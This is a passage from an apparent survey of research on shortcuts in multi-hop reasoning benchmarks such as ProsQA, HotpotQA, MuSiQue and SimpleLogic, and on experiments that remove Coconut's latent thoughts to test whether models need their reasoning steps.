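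This is good evidence that a model can base its answers on a cue in ProsQA's networks, but it applies only partly to the better-known results. Cheng and Zhang's models had no pretraining and were trained on 400,000 questions, over 20 times as many as Hao and colleagues used. Unlike Coconut, their latent models were never trained on written solutions, so the finding that these models mostly ignore the cue does not rule out that Coconut uses it.

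The rebuilt dataset is also only partly free of cues. Its training questions reproduce the statistics of the original networks, including the imbalance in incoming links, although Cheng and Zhang say they controlled the networks so that superficial features would predict the answer no better than chance. They removed the imbalance from a separate set of longer test questions, with 7 to 12 hops, in which the two options are at the ends of equally long paths and have one incoming link each. The No-CoT and pause-token models did clearly worse on this set than the latent models, as expected if the No-CoT and pause-token models had relied on link counts. But longer chains also require more computation, which could also explain the gap, so the matched pairs are the cleaner test. And if the extra links in the long questions never join the two halves of the network, a solver could still find the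 answer by ignoring link direction and checking which option has any connection to the queried person.

For fine-tuned GPT-2 itself, the most informative experiment is one that Jin and colleagues designed for a different purpose. They rewrote a single sentence in a ProsQA question so that the other option became correct, and managed this for 405 of the 500 test questions. For Tom, the edit would change "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus". They then measured how often a model that had answered the original correctly switched to the new right answer:

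| GPT-2 model | Switched to the new right answer |
|---|---|
| No-CoT | 0.3% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CoT | 72.5% |

A model that guessed on the edited questions would have switched about half the time, so the No-CoT figure means that something steered the model strongly away from the right answer. A preference for the option with fewer incoming links fits well, because the edit leaves lempus with none and gives scrompus two. A rule that rejects any option that can be derived for another person fits equally well, because Davis and Alex are both still scrompuses. The model cannot have been searching from Tom, since that search would now end at scrompus. Nor can it have been picking the option closer to Tom, since scrompus is now three links away and lempus is not connected to anything.

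Coconut's result bears directly on the premise that ProsQA cannot be answered reliably without the chain. The model answered 96.5% of the 405 original questions correctly but only about 18% of the edited ones. For 345 of the questions, Jin and colleagues also tried a one-sentence change that left the answer the same. Coconut scored 96.8% on those versions and 20.9% on the versions where the answer changed, so editing alone does not explain the drop. This is the pattern expected from a shortcut that works on ProsQA's original questions but fails on most close variants with different answers.

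There are two objections to this conclusion. First, the edited questions are unlike anything in the training data. ProsQA's program would never offer an option that follows from none of the question's statements, as lempus does after the edit, and a model might handle such a case badly even if it normally reasons well. Second, Coconut may both follow the chain and respond to a cue, and choose the cued answer when the two differ. Even if either objection is right, a high score still doesn't show that the model reasons, because it may have learned regularities of the generator that other valid questions need not share.

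Incoming links are unlikely to fully explain Coconut's 97% score. They can't settle the original question on Tom, where the options have the same number of links. A rule that guesses on such ties can reach 97% only if at most 6% of questions are tied and it gets nearly all the others right. It would be easy to compute the link count's accuracy on the 500 test questions, which would show whether the cue can account for the No-CoT score of 76%, for Coconut's 97%, or for neither.

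## Shortcuts in other multi-step benchmarks

The link-count cue in ProsQA is a by-product of random choices in the program that generated it, but benchmarks made in other ways have similar problems. Crowd workers wrote some, and others come from knowledge graphs, school exams or other question generators. Several are older than ProsQA, so researchers already know how well attempts to repair them worked.

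### When one paragraph is enough

HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, appeared in 2018 and became a standard test of multi-hop reading. Crowd workers wrote each question so that answering it should require information from two paragraphs. In the usual setting, a model receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors, irrelevant paragraphs that share words with the question. Answers receive an F1 score from 0 to 100, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer.

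In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It ran BERT, an early transformer, on each paragraph separately and took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

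One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended reasoning is to identify the animal as the bonobo from a paragraph on the reserve, then find its former name in a paragraph on bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

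People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions of this linked kind and withheld the paragraph for the first hop. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for others who had all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 needed both hops.
- 35 had weak distractors, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the right type of thing.
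- 26 contained redundant clues, so part of the question was enough whatever the distractors were.
- 8 needed only one hop even as written.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Questions that compare two things were harder to answer from a single paragraph. The single-paragraph model was close to chance on those that need a fact about each, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

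Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random choice, and for 88% of questions in SQuAD, most of which need only one hop. So HotpotQA requires more multi-hop reasoning than a one-hop benchmark, but much less than its design implies. The 57% is also a generous estimate of how often such a model could answer the questions, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

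### Do the stronger models take the shortcut?

A model that can only read one paragraph shows that a shortcut exists. It doesn't show that a model with access to all ten paragraphs uses it. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for this that works on any model. For a question with two necessary paragraphs, it has three steps:

1. Delete the first paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
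2. Restore the first paragraph, delete the second, and record both again.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence.

A model can sometimes answer a question that depends on two facts correctly without combining them, which Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning. Their example is the question "Which country became independent in the year the Cold War began?" If only one paragraph gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War began.

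XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler recurrent network scored about the same number of points that disconnected reasoning could not account for. By this measure, most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reading had come from models getting better at disconnected reasoning.

The 17.5 points are best read as a minimum, because the test measures what a model can do with half the evidence. A model that properly connects two paragraphs when it has both might still guess correctly from one, which is the same problem as with the redundant model. Trivedi and colleagues also note that the test penalises a model that already knows the missing fact. This matters more for today's language models, which have learned much of Wikipedia during training.

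In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer…*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) report evidence that is harder to explain by redundancy. They split HotpotQA questions into their individual hops and found that several leading models failed many of these sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly. A model that had reasoned through each hop should usually be able to answer the sub-questions. However, another model generated the sub-questions, so clumsy wording may account for some failures.

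### Attempts to block it

Using better distractors may not rid a benchmark of shortcuts. Min and colleagues added distractors that their single-paragraph model wrongly selected as the source of the answer, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model on questions with this kind of distractor, its score rose to 60.1. A drop in score on altered questions can therefore show that a model relied on a cue without showing that the altered questions are free of cues.

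*MuSiQue*, a later benchmark, tackled the questions themselves. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain the aim with a small calculation. Suppose a model answers each single hop correctly with probability *p*, so that it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *pᵏ*. Suppose it can also answer the last hop alone, without the earlier results, with probability *r*. The chain pays off only if

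r < pᵏ

With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, *pᵏ* is about 0.66. If *r* is 0.7, skipping the first three hops is the better strategy, and training will favour it. The advantage of skipping grows with longer chains, because *pᵏ* shrinks with each added hop while *r* stays the same.

To keep *r* low, Trivedi and colleagues built long questions out of short ones that they had filtered. One of the long questions is which currency people use where Billy Giles died, which takes three hops, from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. Before joining two short questions, they removed the first answer from the second question and checked whether a trained model could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed the filter. They also checked whether a model could answer the first question without any paragraphs.

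They also made sure that the test questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the training set, and drew the distractors from the same pool as the necessary paragraphs. The final set has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. The table compares answer F1 scores on this set with those on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop benchmark, using equal amounts of training data.

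| Solver | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The 2WikiMultihopQA column shows that a partial test can easily give a benchmark's designers too much confidence. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 lower on it than on HotpotQA, and concludes from this that it requires multi-hop reasoning. But HotpotQA was a weak standard of comparison, and a stronger one-paragraph model later reached 60.1 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

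Each of MuSiQue's precautions helped reduce shortcuts. Without the filter on connected questions, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it scored 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5. This last result is relevant to any benchmark that reuses its material, because a model can answer from memory of similar training questions even when a question in principle requires every hop.

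Trivedi and colleagues also paired each question with an unanswerable version that lacks one necessary fact. A model earns points only if it correctly identifies which of the two is answerable. On these pairs, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The stricter scoring was bound to lower both scores, but the one-paragraph model's fall to nearly zero suggests that adding unanswerable versions is an especially good way to prevent shortcuts.

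*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that even GPT-4 performs worse when the text contains a second reasoning chain that looks right except for minor details. Other studies check the intermediate steps instead of relying on final answers. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), annotators marked errors in the written reasoning of six models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. An automated judge matched their hop counts 74% of the time and their error labels 50–75% of the time. *Omanic* (2026) argues that a correct final answer on MuSiQue can hide a failed step, and provides 967 four-hop questions with a checked answer for every hop.

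### Statistics that come with logic problems

ProsQA's invented words remove the cues of real-world text, such as only one animal appearing among the paragraphs. SimpleLogic, an earlier synthetic benchmark, shows that a logic problem without these cues still has statistics that predict its answer. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark. Each problem consists of facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and a query such as whether Alice is sad. The query is true if the facts and rules prove it and false otherwise. Proofs take up to six steps, and the adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules.

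Zhang, Li and colleagues generated problems in two ways. The rule-priority method writes random facts and rules, then works out what follows from them. The label-priority method first decides which properties are true, then writes random facts and rules that agree. They trained a separate BERT model on each kind of problem, using 560,000 problems per kind, and tested each model on both kinds. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing would give about 50%.

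| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Limited capacity can't explain the failures, because Zhang, Li and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The training method could also have produced the failed problems, since each method can produce any problem in the benchmark. However, a problem that is common under one method may be extremely rare under the other. A model trained on both kinds together scored 95.6% on six-step problems of those kinds, but only 55.2% on problems from a slight variation of the label-priority method. The rule-priority model transferred well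 on short proofs, so it may have learned some real inference and relied on statistical patterns for longer ones.

One of those statistics is the number of rules. An extra rule can make more properties provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so the answer is more often true in problems with many rules. It is true for about 50% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules, compared with 93% of those with 80 rules. This correlation follows from logic, so most ways of generating problems will produce some version of it.

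To find out whether BERT used the cue, Zhang, Li and colleagues made a balanced set in which true and false problems were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On this set, the original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. So the cue affected what BERT learned, but removing it closed only a small part of the gap.

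Removing every cue this way would be very expensive. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with a certain feature have the same answer. To balance them without reducing their number, a designer has to generate more problems until there are enough with the rarer answer. The necessary increase is

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so *k* is about 5.5. Among those that also average between 2.65 and 2.75 properties per rule (counting a fact as a rule with one property), 97.5% are true and *k* is 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and *k* is 55.6. Each added feature makes the answer more predictable and the repair harder, and there is no complete list of such features.

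This is a strong argument against fixing a random generator by discarding surplus problems, but it doesn't prove that a fair benchmark is impossible. A designer can instead write matched problems that differ in one sentence and have different answers. The two problems then share every statistic that the changed sentence doesn't affect, including ones nobody has thought of, although that sentence may introduce a cue of its own. ProsQA's two-option format gives similar protection. Both options belong to the same list of facts, so the length of the list can't favour either one. A shortcut would have to use features that differ between the options, such as their incoming links.

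### Facts that occur together

Names that often occur together, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, create shortcuts in benchmarks of real-world facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85% of an earlier set of two-hop questions allowed this or a related kind of shortcut.

They therefore built a replacement, SOCRATES, from pairs of facts in Wikidata. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and discarded any question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions where a name gives away the middle step, such as one asking for the country of the University of Washington. They tested 41 language models on the remaining 7,232 questions. They scored only cases where a model knew both facts separately, and required it to answer without writing any intermediate step.

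Accuracy depended heavily on what connected the two facts. When the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models answered over 80% correctly. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they answered about 6% correctly. When the same models wrote out their steps, their accuracy was much higher and varied less with the type of link.

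The 80% figure is good evidence that models can sometimes make two hops without writing anything down, but it rests on a small sample. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the link, and 6,975 have a year, because the document search removed most of the others. An overall average would therefore mostly reflect the year questions, which are hard for the models. The search also could not cover the models' training data, which is mostly secret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues partly addressed this by checking for pairs of names with Google Search, and the strong results for some types of question persisted.

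More recent surveys agree that shortcuts explain much of the apparent ability. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct associations between the subject and the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a model retrieves the middle fact correctly but its later layers often don't use it. A low score on SOCRATES may therefore come from a failure to connect the hops, even when the first one succeeded.

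### Arithmetic and the last number

In arithmetic, a model can use a shortcut to work out the answer or to read the answer off its own steps. Lin and colleagues' model used the first kind when it merged shuffled equations into one expression. *Opening the Black Box* calls such methods a "bag-of-words" heuristic because they ignore the order of operations.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied the second kind in three small models (one to two billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. He took each model's own correct solutions to GSM8K problems, edited the numbers in them, and let the model fill in the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

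| Written solution | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, correct result | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong result | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the result | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Gemma's scores are low throughout because it performs poorly when its solution is supplied in this format. In all three models, wrong numbers in the steps made almost no difference as long as the correct result was present. A wrong result lowered scores more than a missing one. When the result was missing, Qwen could still complete many of the problems, usually because only one operation remained, but it could not do this when a wrong number replaced the result.

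Wording mattered more than position. When Liu added a wrong number to the end of a correct solution in the phrase "the answer is", the smaller Qwen and Llama models copied it nearly 90% of the time. When the number stood alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. Larger models were more selective. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied a wrong final number in only 9.5% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the kind of number.

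Liu also let the models write freely and found that even their wrong answers matched the last number in the solution 90–96% of the time. He treats this as further evidence that the models copy that number regardless of the reasoning. But a model that does rely on its reasoning and makes a mistake will also report the wrong number it ends on, so this result can't distinguish copying from reasoning with errors.

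A careful person who had worked through a problem would also copy the result from the last line. The fault appears only when that result conflicts with the steps before it. Liu makes no claim about how the models produce those steps, and they may well do the arithmetic while writing them. The answer still depends on the written solution, though mainly on one number in it, so copying is not a bypass.

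The finding suggests that shuffling or corrupting written steps can be an unreliable test of whether those steps matter. If the edit leaves the final result in the text, a model can keep its accuracy even when the earlier steps were essential for producing that result. ProsQA's written solutions also contain the answer. In the example about Tom, the last step ends in the answer, "lempus".

### Answer options alone

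Multiple-choice questions allow an even simpler test, which is to give a model the options without the text it should need to choose between them. Chen and Durrett tried this on WikiHop, a benchmark that requires models to link facts across Wikipedia articles. A small model given the question and options but no articles scored 59.7%, within the 56.0% to 64.8% range of published systems that were given the articles too. In one question about a person's employer, only one option was an organisation that could employ anyone.

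They then turned HotpotQA into a ten-option test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs. The model without paragraphs scored 68.0%, and one that read them scored 70.0%. When they instead trained the reading model to find answers in the text and gave it the options only afterward, it scored 76.0%. Training on multiple-choice questions seems to have taught the earlier reading model to match questions with options instead of reading the paragraphs.

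In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models the answer options without the questions. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover school science (ARC), college subjects (MMLU) and graduate subjects (SuperGPQA). All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone.

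Models' written reasoning suggests how they answer correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues read 180 examples from three models on ARC. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but the models more often ruled out false statements, recalled relevant facts or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option.

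Balepur and colleagues argue that strategies like these are less of a problem because they draw on the knowledge the exam is meant to test. This seems right for an exam on science facts, so a high score without the question is not automatically a flaw. However, a model's written reasoning may misdescribe how it chose its answer, although these examples passed several standard checks. A model might also reconstruct a question because it saw the benchmark during training, which Balepur and colleagues could not rule out.

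The standard should be stricter for a benchmark meant to require a chain of inferences, because recalling a fact about the right option may show knowledge but doesn't show that the model can link several facts. In an options-only test, a model should do no better than chance on ProsQA, since the options are interchangeable invented words in random order. ProsQA's cues are in the facts, so a useful partial-input test would have to remove some of those, such as every fact about the person in the query.

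Shallow cues in the answer options are sometimes easy to remove. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model shown only these options chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the correct option with a kitchen item, such as a gas stove, the model no longer picked the correct answer from the options alone.

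### Cues planted on purpose

In all these studies, researchers had to find a cue before they could test for it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues, who argue that Coconut's latent thoughts are placeholders, instead added cues to the training data and used Coconut to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on it.

In their first experiment, they changed MMLU's training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, but left the test questions balanced. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. The model still used what it knew, but it seems to have learned to choose C when it was unsure, which would have been a good policy on the training questions.

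The second experiment had a much stronger effect. Zhang, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a passage of at least 400 words about the answer to each HotpotQA question, without revealing that it was the answer. They added these passages to the training questions and then tested the model in three conditions. Its accuracy was

- almost 100% when the passage was about the right answer,
- 13% when there was no passage, and
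- almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions. The planted cue had therefore replaced whatever method the model would otherwise have learned.

The experiments by Zhang, Tang and colleagues can't support their conclusion that Coconut encourages reliance on shortcuts. The researchers trained only Coconut models on the planted cues, with no CoT or No-CoT model for comparison. Any model might learn to name the subject of a long passage if doing so gave the right answer throughout training. To attribute this reliance to latent thoughts, one would need to train a CoT model on the same questions for the same length of time and show that it relied less on the passages.

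Their closest substitute is a comparison within one training run. After the first pass through the data, when the model still wrote out all its steps, it followed the misleading passages to a wrong answer about 20% of the time. From the second pass onward, after latent thoughts had begun to replace the written steps, it did so nearly 100% of the time. But by then the model had also seen every planted cue twice, so the additional training could have caused the same increase.

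The results show that Coconut offers no protection against a strong cue. Fewer than 10% of the answers from the model trained without passages followed misleading passages, so the results don't show that Coconut takes shortcuts on unmodified benchmarks.

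## Does the model need its reasoning steps? Removing them

Four groups have removed Coconut's latent thoughts to test whether its 97% score on ProsQA depends on them. Each found that Coconut did almost as well with no latent thoughts as with its usual six. Premise 2 of the argument from high scores to step-by-step reasoning, that the answer needs the model's steps, is therefore false for these models on nearly all questions. It is harder to say how they find the answer instead.

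### Stopping a model early

An experimenter can stop Coconut early by inserting the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five latent thoughts instead of the usual six. The question and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the missing thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compare the answer at each length with the answer after all six latent thoughts, using two measures:

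- **First match** is the smallest number of latent thoughts at which the model gives the same answer as it does after six.
- **Stable match** is the smallest number from which it keeps giving that answer, however many more latent thoughts it has.

A hypothetical run on the question about Tom might look like this:

| Latent thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | scrompus | scrompus | lempus | scrompus | lempus | lempus | lempus |

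The first match is at two. The model changes its answer again at three, so the stable match is at four. These are 33% and 67% of the full six, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe average such percentages over all the questions. For CoT models, they remove whole written steps instead.

Both measures compare the model's answers with each other, not with the correct answer. A model that always chose the first option would have a stable match of zero, so the measures mean little without the accuracies.

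The end marker also doesn't guarantee an immediate answer. In the middle stages of Coconut's training, it comes before the remaining written steps, so a model stopped early could still reason through the missing steps by writing them out as text. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary Coconut often skips straight to the answer, probably because the later training stages override what it learned in the earlier ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two options, without letting it write anything.

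### Results on ProsQA

Two of the studies give exact accuracies for Coconut with and without its latent thoughts, in per cent:

| Study | Base model | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-360M | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
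| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Aswal and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Removing latent thoughts lowers the score by at most one percentage point. Without any latent thoughts, the GPT-2 models still score more than 20 points above the No-CoT models that other groups trained, so latent thoughts at test time cannot account for most of that lead.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stable matches show the same pattern and add a comparison with written reasoning. The figures are average percentages of the full set of steps. The arithmetic problems come from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

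| Base model | Benchmark | CoT | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | Arithmetic | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

On the two logic benchmarks, the CoT models needed between 47% and 98% of their steps, while the latent models needed almost none. The contrast is real, but the ProsQA figure for GPT-2 probably overstates it. A CoT model that guessed between the two options whenever it was cut off would match its full-length answer half the time with no steps, so on average its first match would come no later than halfway through its steps. GPT-2's first match came 92% of the way through on average. The most likely explanation is that the interrupted model usually gave neither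 option, because its training never included answering early. If so, part of the 98% reflects a lack of practice at answering early rather than a need for every step.

Latent thoughts could change the model's confidence without changing its answer. For instance, they might raise the probability of lempus from 60% to 99% when the model would choose it either way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for this and found that on both logic benchmarks, the probability of the model's final answer stayed near 100% on average, however many latent thoughts it had. On arithmetic, the probability rose with each added latent thought.

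Their models with three answering modes give further support. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 and Llama versions of Coconut each got exactly the same score whether they answered directly or used latent thoughts. These models had been trained to answer directly, so the direct mode was not unfamiliar to them. But that training may also have taught them to do without latent thoughts, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary Coconut than the removal experiments.

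### Where removal does hurt

Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent thoughts in Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. On ProsQA, accuracy stayed almost flat for the first three, even with no latent thoughts. CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, which shows that the test can detect a drop.

CoLaR's result also shows that whether a model needs reasoning steps depends on how it was trained as well as on the task. A No-CoT GPT-2 gets about 76% on the same questions, so a network of that size can do much better than chance without any steps. The CoLaR model had not learned to do this, perhaps because its latent thoughts are supervised more closely in training.

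Removing the latent thoughts lowered every method's accuracy on arithmetic in Cui and colleagues' experiments. CODI on Llama scored about 30% without them, compared with 55.6% at full length. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's No-CoT Llama scored 30.1% on the same kind of problem, so CODI without its latent thoughts does about as well as a model that never had any. Coconut depends more on them. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, removing them reduced the GPT-2 version's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, well below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's No-CoT GPT-2 scored.

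The same training method can therefore produce a model that needs its latent thoughts on one benchmark but not on another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that researchers should check whether latent thoughts are necessary before trying to interpret them, so they restrict their decoding experiments to arithmetic.

### How small a difference could these tests detect?

The ProsQA test set has 500 questions, so the drop from 98.0% to 97.8% that Aswal and colleagues report is a net change of one question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the 300 validation questions, so their largest drop, one percentage point, is a net change of three questions.

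Because a model answers the same questions in both conditions, only the questions whose result changes are informative. Let *b* be the number that it gets right only with latent thoughts and *c* the number that it gets right only without them. The change in accuracy on *n* questions is then

(b − c) / n

If latent thoughts made no difference, each changed question would be equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*. The chance that all the changes go the same way, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, for five questions and about 3% for six. By the usual 5% standard, the smallest detectable drop is therefore six questions, which is 1.2 points on the test set and 2 points on the validation set.

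Any changes in the opposite direction raise the threshold. If removing the latent thoughts corrects two wrong answers, it must also make ten right answers wrong before the difference is significant, a net drop of 1.6 points on 500 questions or 2.7 on 300. These experiments can therefore rule out a large contribution from latent thoughts, but they could easily miss a contribution of one point.

Scores can also stay equal when removing the reasoning steps corrects some answers and spoils as many others. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that their Coconut model answered 17 of the 500 test questions (3.4%) correctly with latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these questions the model's confidence in the answer was much lower from the start, and they suggest that latent thoughts may be necessary in such cases. The model may have answered other questions correctly only without latent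 thoughts, so the net drop in accuracy could be smaller than 3.4 points.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 version of Coconut shows no sign of such a group. Its stable match has an average and a standard deviation of zero, so its answer did not change on any of the 500 questions. The Llama version has a standard deviation of 0.7, which is consistent with the model needing one latent thought on a single question. The two studies score answers differently, and separately trained models may also differ in how often they need their latent thoughts.

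### A Coconut model that did better without its thoughts

Aswal and colleagues also tested a version of Coconut with a perturbed curriculum. Ordinary Coconut goes through its training stages in order, so by the end it no longer trains on solutions with many written steps. In the perturbed version, training draws examples from other stages with probability 0.3, so the model continues to train on a mixture of written and latent steps until the end.

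The table gives the GPT-2 results in per cent. It includes pause-as-thought, a control that follows Coconut's training schedule but replaces the latent thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so nothing feeds back into the model.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
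| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The perturbed model lost 4.2 points on ProsQA, a net change of 21 questions, which is probably too many to be chance. It gained 8.3 points on arithmetic, which is odd because a model should not improve when it loses its only reasoning steps.

The model probably wrote its steps out instead. Some of its training examples keep all the written steps, so it may treat a question without latent thoughts as one of those. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of Aswal and colleagues' CoT model. When Cui and colleagues gave fewer latent thoughts to a similar variant, which mixes examples from earlier training stages into later ones, it produced the remaining steps as text.

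If this is right, the 4.2-point drop on ProsQA is the difference between using latent steps and written steps, and doesn't show what the model could do with no steps. The drop would also be weak support for Aswal and colleagues' view that models shouldn't be sorted into those that use their latent thoughts and those that bypass them. Aswal and colleagues do have other evidence, from interventions on the vectors themselves.

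Neither change recurred on Llama. The perturbed model scored 99.8% on ProsQA with and without latent thoughts. Its arithmetic accuracy fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%, which is again close to the CoT model's 53.3%.

### Could the search happen while the model reads the question?

Without the latent thoughts, the model still runs every token of the question, and the few tokens of the answer, through all of its layers. A solution of three to six steps needs only two to five hops, because the first step copies a fact from the question. If each layer handled one link of the path, GPT-2's 12 layers would be enough for even the longest solutions. At the last position in the question, one layer could bring in the facts about Tom, the next the rules that start from terpus, and so on until the path reached lempus.

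Fewer layers would be enough if the network merged rules in parallel, as transformers can when they reproduce the states of an automaton. A transformer's attention only reaches backwards, but it could still combine two rules at whichever of their sentences comes later. This creates a rule that covers two links. A second round of merging can join two such rules to cover four links, and a third can cover eight. After *k* rounds, the network can cover paths of up to 2ᵏ links, so a path of *L* links needs

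log₂ L

rounds, rounded up. The longest solutions in ProsQA have five hops and would need only three rounds.

This arithmetic shows that the search could fit, but not that GPT-2 performs it. GPT-2 splits a name such as gerpus into three tokens, so some layers have to put names back together and connect each subject with its category before the model can follow any links. To merge rules in parallel, the model must also track many branches at once in hidden states of only 768 numbers. No-CoT GPT-2 has the same 12 layers but gets only about three in four questions right, so depth alone doesn't guarantee that a model learns to search.

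There is some indirect evidence that depth helps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Without latent thoughts, average accuracy rose from 31% with two layers to 68% with eight. With twelve layers, the average was only 54%, and accuracy varied widely between runs.

The researchers acknowledge that the model may reason outside the steps that were removed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say it may do some kind of search "as the prompt is being processed", Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say it may have internalized the steps, and Aswal and colleagues say other circuits may take over when the latent thoughts are missing.

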